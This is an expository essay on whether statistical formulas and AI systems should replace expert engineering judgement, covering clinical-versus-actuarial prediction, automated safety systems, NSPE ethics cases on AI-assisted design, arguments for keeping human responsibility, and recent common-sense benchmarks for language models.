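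Even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. A linear model puts each piece of evidence on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past cases, but Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, made them all equal. In one task, the formula used a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the previous college to predict how teachers would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but the formula also did better than human judges in four other tasks.

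| Task | People | Formula imitating them | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predicting grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting teachers' ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Estimating values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

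Researchers made the formulas in the second column of figures by finding the weights that best reproduced each person's own predictions. The formulas then predicted better than the people they were based on, because they applied the same weights to every case, without the lapses that distraction causes in people.

In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors described features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had described did. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. Similarly, an inspector would still have to examine each bridge and rate its cracking, corrosion and drainage, but a formula might then use those ratings to rank the bridges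 for repair.

### Noise and averages

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer an explanation in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. At an insurance company, they asked underwriters to set premiums independently for the same five invented customers. The premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had expected. Noise arises because some people are generally stricter than others, people react differently to particular features of a case, and the same person can decide differently on another day.

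Suppose several engineers independently estimate how far a foundation will settle. Each engineer's error consists of the group's average error, called the bias, plus that engineer's own deviation from the group's average. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. There is no third term because the deviations average out to zero. If the engineers' estimates are 2 mm too high on average and have a standard deviation of 10 mm, their score is 2² + 10² = 104. A formula that is always 5 mm too high scores 5² + 0² = 25. The formula has more than twice the bias but less than a quarter of the squared error. These figures are invented, but the equation holds for any set of estimates.

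According to the equation, averaging five engineers' independent estimates reduces noise² from 100 to 20 and the score to 24, slightly better than the formula's. This works only if the engineers don't share their deviations, as they might if the same person had trained them all. It also takes five engineers' time. The formula is easier to improve, since anyone who discovers that it is always 5 mm too high can subtract 5 mm. A firm can measure its noise without waiting for any building to settle, by giving the same site data to several engineers and comparing their answers.

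The example understates the noise in using a formula, because engineers often choose the inputs. In a simple elastic calculation, settlement is inversely proportional to the stiffness of the soil. If one engineer reads the test results as a stiffness of 20 megapascals and gets a settlement of 30 mm, a colleague who reads them as 30 megapascals will get 20 mm. A real formula's error also varies from site to site, so it may be nearly right on one clay and 30 mm out on another. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though an overestimate may waste money on piles and an underestimate may lead to a cracked building.

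Recht gives a more general explanation, which starts from how forecasts are scored. Suppose that 20 of 100 pumps with identical records will fail within a year. A forecaster gives each pump a probability of failing, p, and the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the pump fails and 0 if it does not. The best single forecast is the failure rate, 0.2, which has an average penalty of 0.16. An engineer who wavers between 0.1 and 0.3 without any further information has an average penalty of 0.17. To do better than 0.16, she needs information that is not in the records, such as the sound of a worn bearing.

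Recht calls the contest a rigged game because, once people agree to score by averages on a fixed set of data, a statistical rule wins almost by definition, provided the future resembles the past. Recht adds that someone affected by a single decision cares more about that decision than about the average.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. Someone who lives below a dam also wants it assessed by the method that is wrong least often, unless something suggests that this dam is an exception. A formula that makes fewer mistakes could still make worse ones, which an average can hide. Engineers can account for this by giving severe errors a larger penalty, but someone has to decide how much larger.

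### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl recognised that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But anyone who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg should put the chance near zero. The perched water table behind Rustell's retaining wall was a fact of this kind.

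Experts see more exceptions to a formula (Meehl's "broken legs") than there are. Meehl proposed recording the cases in which an expert claimed to have spotted an exception and checking how often the expert was right. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no inspection decisions and gets 900 right, and an engineer overrides it in 50 cases. If the formula was wrong in 30 of them, she removes 30 errors and adds 20, so the total falls from 100 to 90. If it was wrong in only 15, she removes 15 and adds 35, so the total rises to 120. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. Overrides picked at random would be right about one time in ten, so she has to be far better than chance at finding the exceptions.

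Experts won only a few of the comparisons in Grove's review, and in nearly all of those they had more information than the formula, as one would expect if broken legs matter. Yet Snijders found that managers who saw the model's predictions did better than unaided managers but worse than the model alone, so their changes to its predictions did more harm than good overall. The result does not separate changes based on a definite fact, as in Meehl's example, from changes based on a hunch. Collins quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote about Snijders's research, advising companies to track how human overrides perform against the algorithm. An engineering firm could do this by recording the reason for each override and its outcome.

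Organisations can also drop a good formula because its mistakes stand out. These mistakes may look absurd to experts, who find one another's mistakes reasonable. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, though no clinician had ever done better.

Counting errors is the wrong test when one kind of error costs much more than the other. If extra boreholes cost £20,000 and rebuilding a failed wall would cost £1 million, the boreholes are worth drilling when there is more than a 2% chance that they will prevent the failure. An engineer whose unease about the ground was right only one time in twenty would still save her clients money on average. She would lose them money if she were right only one time in a hundred, so Meehl's demand for a record applies to her as well.

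*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found much less advantage for formulas than Grove had. It examined 31 studies of 13 medical conditions, which contained 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgement, and counted missed diagnoses separately from false alarms. In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, though in nine of these the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in the other two, but in those two it raised more false alarms.

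Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences arose because the doctors and the rules drew the line between "ill" and "not ill" in different places. Anyone can miss fewer cases by calling more people ill. Where to draw the line depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, so the choice is as much about values as accuracy. Doctors who examine a patient can also use more information than the few items on a rule's checklist. The review therefore does not overturn Meehl's finding about experts and formulas with the same information, but it does show that a formula's advantage can disappear in ordinary practice. Engineers on site, like these doctors, often have information that a formula lacks. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) adds that better predictions of illness do not establish that making doctors follow guidelines would improve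 treatment.

Learned systems may reduce the number of "broken legs", the cases where a formula lacks a decisive fact, because they can take in much more than the test scores and checklists of 1954. As Recht notes, language models can now process detailed medical records. A system might find a forgotten trench in site photographs or old drawings, but only if someone photographed the ground or kept the drawings.

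### Protective devices that act without approval

Engineers deliberately automate some decisions, often because people are too slow. A short circuit on a high-voltage line can raise the current to many times its normal level and damage equipment. A protective relay measures the current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when they cross set limits. The breaker typically cuts power to the line within about a tenth of a second. A person needs roughly twice as long just to react to a light, and would also have to work out which line had failed.

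Engineers choose the limits months or years in advance, and the choice can turn out badly. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because its high current and low voltage looked like a short circuit, although there was none. The loss of the line set off cascading failures that left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power.

Nuclear reactors can shut down automatically, which engineers call a trip. In a common design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If a measurement such as pressure or power passes a set limit, breakers cut the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also trip the reactor, but the automatic system works without them. Many plants have four separate measuring channels and trip when any two show that a limit has been passed,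 so a single faulty channel can neither cause a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. If each channel had a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the failures were independent, three or more would fail together about four times in a million. The main danger is a shared fault, such as a technician calibrating all four channels wrongly.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a strong case for such automation. The reactor tripped as designed, and emergency pumps automatically began to inject water. The operators then cut the flow because an instrument led them to believe that the system held too much water, and about half the core melted. Automatic systems have also caused disasters. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed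 346 people. Two-out-of-four voting is designed to prevent a single bad reading from triggering an automatic system in this way.

Fighter aircraft provide an unusually clear record of lives saved by automation. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, preoccupied or unconscious from the forces of a sharp turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Defence Blog reports that the pilot does not have to act but can override the manoeuvre.

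The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Edwards AFB in California reports that one of the pilots, a trainee who passed out in a turn, later met the people who had tested the system there. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. A count of saves leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not measure the net benefit. But there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a dive will crash, so each save is easier to believe than most claims about accidents that did not occur.

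The designers also took care not to interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which oversees US fighter units, says the system was required to activate only when necessary. The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan's air force asked for faster installation after an F-16 without the system disappeared on a night flight. The pilot had reported a computer fault that hid the aircraft's altitude and flight path, so it is uncertain whether Auto GCAS would have helped.

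Relays, reactor trips and Auto GCAS follow rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. Each also has one action that is safe in almost any circumstances. A relay disconnects the line, a reactor trip drops the rods, and Auto GCAS climbs. The case for letting a system act without approval is weaker where no such action exists. Closing a bridge, for example, protects the people on it but may cut a town off from its hospital.

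### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a direct comparison between a learned system and experts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to the news agency AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares it with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

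Part of one season includes only a few storms, so the size of the lead could change. The official forecasts were also not purely human, because the forecasters could consult the model. Even with its prediction and other evidence, they forecast the storms' paths less accurately than the model did, much as Snijders's managers did worse than the model they had consulted. An extra day of warning is valuable to an engineer deciding when to lower a crane or evacuate an oil platform.

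### Repeated predictions and one-off designs

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right and then forecast again, but a bridge designer may wait decades for evidence. Even then, a bridge that is still standing does not show whether its safety margin was ample or barely enough. The record of formulas might therefore provide little evidence about design.

Some engineering decisions fit Meehl's conditions well. A water company with thousands of pipes has to predict which will burst, and it later learns which did. The same is true of predicting which pumps will need maintenance, or how far a foundation will settle if someone measures the settlement. However, Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 past cases for each variable before they do better than equal weights. Ten variables would therefore require 150 to 200 cases, which a water company will have, but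 nobody has records of that many failed suspension bridges.

Dawes argued that a formula can be useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, if people know which variables matter and in which direction. That condition often fails in engineering, because increasing a helpful variable does not always improve the design. Adding steel to a concrete beam makes it stronger, but with too much steel the concrete can crush suddenly, before the beam sags enough for anyone to notice the danger. An engineer can write a formula that accounts for this only if she already understands how the beam fails.

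A dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s comes closer to a design decision. The police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop someone from firing back, opponents said it would cause worse injuries, and both sides argued over particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. They combined the ratings using a formula with equal weights. The bullet with the best score was more likely to stop an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

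The formula may have contributed little. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have chosen one of those eight. Much of the progress came from separating what people wanted in a bullet from what each bullet would do. Engineers can likewise separate the chance that a seal will fail from the decision to launch.

Dawes also answered people who said that experts would predict better than formulas if the outcomes were more important or more distant. He replied that these critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. This is a fair reply about predictions, since experts also find the distant future hard to foresee. It is less convincing about whole designs, because the studies did not test any. Meehl thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions when no formula could propose answers to them.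 Learned systems can now propose designs, so that reason for relying on experts has weakened. But in the studies of formulas, the questions and possible answers were fixed in advance, so the results are not evidence about who should decide which designs to consider or how much risk the public should bear.

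## The case for keeping human authority whatever the machine's skill

Some writers on computing, and much of the engineering profession, hold that people ought not to hand over certain decisions to machines, even if machines could make them well. Their grounds are similar to those for letting a town's residents decide how to spend their own flood-defence money. An outside consultant might choose better than the residents, but would still have no right to make the choice for them. A machine's good record could therefore refute the claim that machines cannot decide well, but not the claim that people ought to keep the decision.

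### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known argument of this kind. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should limit what they ask computers to do.

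Weizenbaum set these limits even though he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. He repeated this view in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review of the book by McCarthy, one of the researchers who described the frame problem. He thought, however, that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes the book's central passage, in which Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". He argued that even a computer's correct decisions would rest on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept.

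A defendant is owed a correct verdict and reasons that somebody is prepared to defend. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. An engineering agency that floods a farm to save a town has a similar duty to the farmer.

Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that deciding is a programmable computation, whereas choosing requires judgement and can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Suppose engineers have to recommend a route for a bypass. A program can decide by combining each route's cost, travel time and loss of woodland in a weighted formula and picking the best score. But somebody has to choose how many minutes of travel time a hectare of old woodland is worth, or refuse to compare them in that way. A language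 model can now suggest weights, or argue for a route without using any, so the distinction no longer separates what people can produce from what machines can. We still have to ask whose values should settle the route.

Part of Weizenbaum's case depends on the state of technology. In an extract quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he reasons that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine. The claim about unacceptable bases for decisions would be unaffected, but it needs more support. McCarthy asked what could be wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while harming the patient, and that treatment by a machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects.

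Weizenbaum's argument has some force in psychotherapy, where how people are treated is part of the result, but much less in the design of a retaining wall. A program that calculates the soil pressure in place of a person does not degrade the people living below the wall. The argument therefore applies better to engineering decisions that set some people's interests against others', such as whose land to flood, than to technical findings.

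### A checked report and an unchecked design

Engineering bodies argue more from responsibility than from wisdom. In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers holds that civil engineers must remain responsible for planning, designing, building and operating projects, because AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement. Tests could refute the claim about experience and judgement, but the claim about accountability would hold however skilled the machine, as long as nobody can revoke its licence or make it answer to a court.

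The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), another American body, has examined the question in more detail. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases to guide engineers. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with two jobs for one client. A must write a report on a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site A has observed for over a year, and prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. A has strong technical skills but is less confident about writing, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts has retired. A therefore uses AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool to produce a preliminary design. The drafting tool is new to the market, and A had never used it before.

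A checks the report thoroughly, including by comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for existing text that matches its wording. A then seals the draft, formally taking professional responsibility for it, and sends it to the client without mentioning AI. A gives the design only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The client also finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks key safety features required by local regulations.

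The Board concluded that using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent and had checked the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations. The Board treated the upload as equivalent to publishing the information because the software was open-source. But using open-source software does not necessarily expose information, since people can run it on their own computers without sending the data anywhere.

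On the design, the Board concluded that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans. The Board found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant part. In its discussion, the Board went further and treated the AI's contribution as something A should have disclosed under the rule on giving credit for work.

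The Board contributes a rule about conduct, which is that work generated by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people. One case in which a careful check succeeds and a hasty one fails does not show how often careful checks work.

### Earlier rulings on computers

The Board had already considered computer-aided drafting and design in 1990, in NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6). It decided that engineers could seal drawings that they or others under their direction had made with such a system, if they had checked and reviewed the drawings "in some detail". It also warned that an engineer might be tempted to adopt the system's solution without fully understanding it, because the system had worked well before.

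Case 90-6 also softened an earlier ruling, Case 86-2. In that case, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans without checking them in detail, because there were too many projects and he trusted his staff. The Board found this unethical, and read "direction" and "control" so strictly that an engineer would apparently have had to do all the work on the drawings in person. Many engineers objected that this contradicted normal practice. The Board then decided that an engineer could seal other people's plans after checking and reviewing them in some detail.

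In Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), a chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities buys a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then starts offering the service. The Board found this unethical and declared that technology must never replace engineering judgement. The engineer's main failing was not being competent to judge the computer's designs. In Case 24-2, the Board acknowledged that Engineer A was competent, but Engineer A did not apply that competence to the design.

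The reasoning in Case 90-6 poses a problem for anyone who wants human authority to be permanent. The Board explained that its code must reflect prevailing practice and not set an impossible standard. If most firms began letting software make routine design decisions, the same reasoning could lead the Board to accept that too.

### Supervising software like an intern

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (2021) quotes the society's definition of responsible charge, which requires the engineer to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise those who make them. Reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the design does not meet this definition. The Board applied it to Engineer A in Case 24-2, but it also compared using AI to giving an engineering intern a problem to solve in that opinion. The supervising engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges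 the intern's recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it and finding that it meets professional standards.

These two ideas are hard to reconcile. When software turns a few instructions into a complete set of plans, an engineer who checks them, however carefully, is reviewing finished documents. The Board seems to resolve this through the guidelines and constraints. An engineer who chooses the wall type, design groundwater level and loads before running the software has taken part in the design.

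But the Board did not apply this consistently. It held that the report had stayed under A's direction and control because A had reviewed it, checked facts and adjusted the text, though A did all of this after the software had produced a draft. A report on a contaminant may contain fewer engineering decisions than a set of plans, which would justify some leniency, but the Board did not give that reason.

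The 2021 opinion, Case 20-02, helps to show that a reviewer also needs the data behind a design. A public agency had decided how to repair each segment of its underground utility lines, and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design and reviewed the drawings, but never received the data on the condition of the lines. The Board concluded that it would be unethical for this engineer to seal the drawings, and warned against "plan-stamping". An engineer using AI can be in a much better position if she has the borehole records and the power to reject the software's layout.

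She would still face a difficulty, because the definition lets "others" make engineering decisions under a professional engineer's supervision but does not specify whether software counts. If it does, it may make decisions as an intern does. If only people count, she must personally make every engineering decision in the generated plans and loses much of the benefit of using the software.

An intern is also easier to supervise than software in some ways, because a supervisor usually sees the work in stages and, after a few months, knows what kind of mistake the intern makes. Engineers can recreate some of these conditions, for instance by having the software stop for approval after it proposes a structural system. A workable standard would be that the engineer can reopen any decision that affects safety, which fits most of the Board's rulings. She would need to know that the decision had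 been made, and have the information to reconsider it and the authority to change it.

### The responsibility gap

If AI cannot be held accountable, somebody else must be, but in *The responsibility gap* (2004) the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can be. In his view, people can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer for what happens if the machine departs from its specification.

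A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of lifts that adapt to an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but the lifts learn partly by making mistakes. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this mistake, so Matthias concludes that neither can justly be blamed for it.

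Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert confirm each decision of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, because the system is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machine. Engineers would face the same problem if they used a learned system to monitor thousands of bridges because they had too few inspectors. Supervision also fails when a machine works too fast for a person to follow or has better information than its supervisor.

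The gap is narrower than it first appears. The weights of many learned systems stay fixed until the developers release a new version, so engineers can test the version they are going to use, although they cannot predict everything it will do. Someone also decides to put the system to work. An engineer who connects an unpredictable controller to the gates of a dam may have no control over what it does on a particular night, but she did control whether to connect it. Matthias similarly concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

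Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, and that moral practice and the law will have to adapt. He does not conclude that people must approve every decision. The responsibility gap supports human authority only for decisions where having somebody who can answer for the particular result is worth slower or less automated work. That is plausible for closing the only bridge to a hospital, but not for choosing which floor to send a lift to.

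### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and extend it to other machines, including self-driving cars. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might merely press a button whenever a light comes on, so they propose two conditions, both of which they consider necessary.

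Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bridge-inspection system could fail similarly if inspectors hired boats only for bridges that already worried them. It might learn to treat a photograph taken from the water as a sign that the bridge is in poor condition.

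Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how people can fail to meet this condition even when everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

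Engineer A's case looks similar, but it is better described as a failure by A than as a gap in which nobody is to blame. A accepted responsibility by sealing the plans without knowing what the drafting tool was likely to leave out. But the condition also covers a person who was in a position to understand, and A could have tried the tool on an old project first.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A protective relay can satisfy both if the engineer who sets its limits understands how it will behave and accepts responsibility for it. The relay that disconnected the Ohio line in 2003 failed to track the relevant reason, because it acted when there was no short circuit.

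Engineers can also improve tracking by changing where a system works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A firm could likewise limit a design tool to standard culverts on well-surveyed ground, where it has fewer unusual facts to miss.

The conditions do not specify whose reasons should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Similarly, a design tool might follow a developer's wish to build as cheaply as the building code allows. Someone other than the developer would need to speak for the people who will live in the building.

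### Authority and blame

Requiring a person to sign may only ensure that there is somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where blame falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

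One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island accident. No instrument directly showed the cooling water level, so the operators who cut the emergency flow had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Two days earlier, workers had left valves closed after a test, and no indicator in the control room showed the mistake. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the sequence but had kept the reactor running. Early news reports still blamed human error. Because the control room's design helped cause the operators' mistake, the accident is weaker evidence for removing people from control than it seems.

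Suppose a firm asks one engineer to seal 20 AI-generated designs in an eight-hour day. She has 24 minutes to understand each project and check the design. Her seal makes her answerable for designs she cannot have checked properly, and it may help shield the firm and the software developer. This is a strong objection to any rule that requires only a signature, including a legal duty of human oversight that a firm can satisfy on paper. The objection does not apply to a rule that gives the engineer enough time and information and the power to refuse. Only evidence on how well reviewers catch errors can show whether such a rule would be enough.

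Another option is to hold the company liable and have no human decider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires things like knowledge and intention. A firm could therefore have to compensate people for a collapsed wall even if no person had decided on its design. The firm also has more money and more influence over the software than any one engineer, so making it pay could do more to encourage proper testing.

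Company liability works well for compensation, but it mostly takes effect after the damage. A licensed engineer can stop a project beforehand. NSPE's code forbids engineers from sealing plans that do not meet engineering standards, and if an employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw. A firm that wants to finish on time is badly placed to check itself in this way. An outside regulator could do it, with or without software, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the regulator's software and the firm's disagreed.

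The argument from seals and licences also applies to only a minority of engineers in the United States, because most are not licensed. Many work for manufacturers, whose employees are often exempt from the licensing rules. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) proposes to hold people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would extend personal responsibility to many software developers, but NSPE is a society of licensed engineers, who have an interest in the value of a licence.

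Many of the engineers who design airliners have no licence, yet airliners are very safe. Manufacturers and regulators divide the authority to approve a design among named people and departments. Human authority in engineering therefore does not depend on the American system, in which licensed engineers seal designs. Any alternative would still have to identify who can stop the work and who must explain a failure.

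### When refusing a tool is negligent

Insisting on human authority could also lead engineers to reject tools that would make the public safer. According to an article by lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq, American law usually judges engineers by the care and competence that reputable members of their profession ordinarily show. It does not require them to adopt every feasible improvement. The law on defective products can be stricter. In *Chown v. USM Corp.*, the Iowa Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot excuse ignoring a feasible safety advance on the grounds that the whole industry ignored it too.

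The lawyers expect this difference to shrink as reliable AI tools become common. Once most competent engineers use a tool that finds dangerous errors, an engineer who refuses it falls below the ordinary standard of the profession. The article compares this with refusing to use computer-aided design today. It is predicting how courts will rule, and it cites no case in which an engineer was found negligent for not using AI. But the prediction follows from a standard based on what other engineers do, and ASCE's code is consistent with it. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, says the code requires engineers to consider both the capabilities and the limitations of new technology, which encourages useful innovations as well as caution.

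An engineer can have a duty to use a tool without having a duty to obey it. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers working alone miss 20 of every 1,000 dangerous faults in designs. When they can see a checking system's findings and overrule them, they miss eight. The system working alone misses five. An engineer who refuses to use the system therefore misses 12 more faults than if she used it and kept the final say, which is hard to defend. Giving the system the final say would remove another three. Human authority would not conflict with safety if her overrides caught more faults than they let through, but the purchasing managers in Snijders's study made a model's predictions worse when they changed them.

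Keeping the engineer's power to overrule the system would mean missing three faults in every 1,000. Weizenbaum might have accepted errors like these to keep human authority in a court or a psychiatrist's office. People who live below a retaining wall could reasonably refuse to accept them just so that a human being can make the final judgement of the wall's strength. When engineers and the public have to choose whose land to flood, errors can't be counted in this way because there is no correct answer.

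An engineer could also keep authority over the system while giving up the power to overrule its individual findings. She would decide which designs it may check, answer for that decision, and withdraw the system if it began to miss more faults.

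## Whether current systems show common sense and engineering reasoning

In 2026 AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, and language models now answer most written engineering questions well. They do much worse when they have to infer what is happening in a picture or produce a design that meets all its requirements. Checking software can find many of their design errors and prompt the models to correct them, but only the kinds of error its developers built it to detect.

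### Common sense in words and pictures

For years, researchers tested machines' common sense with Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." People see at once that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". Hector Levesque, who proposed the test in 2011, expected a program to need everyday knowledge to pass it. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of the schemas right, partly by using patterns in the wording, and researchers moved on to other tests.

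In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. But on average those five passed 86% of the families, where passing meant getting all four variants right on each of four tries.

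If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must have clustered on certain questions. The five best models also answered every question correctly at least once in four tries, so anyone who had asked them each question four times would have seen conflicting answers wherever they went wrong and known which questions to check.

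Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% does not estimate how models do on easy questions in general. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that the leading models improved significantly on the exam over six months. Common sense makes up only a small part of the exam. Of the 544 questions, 16 concern everyday physics, such as gravity, and eight concern cause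 and effect. Most of the others test whether a model looks carefully and follows instructions.

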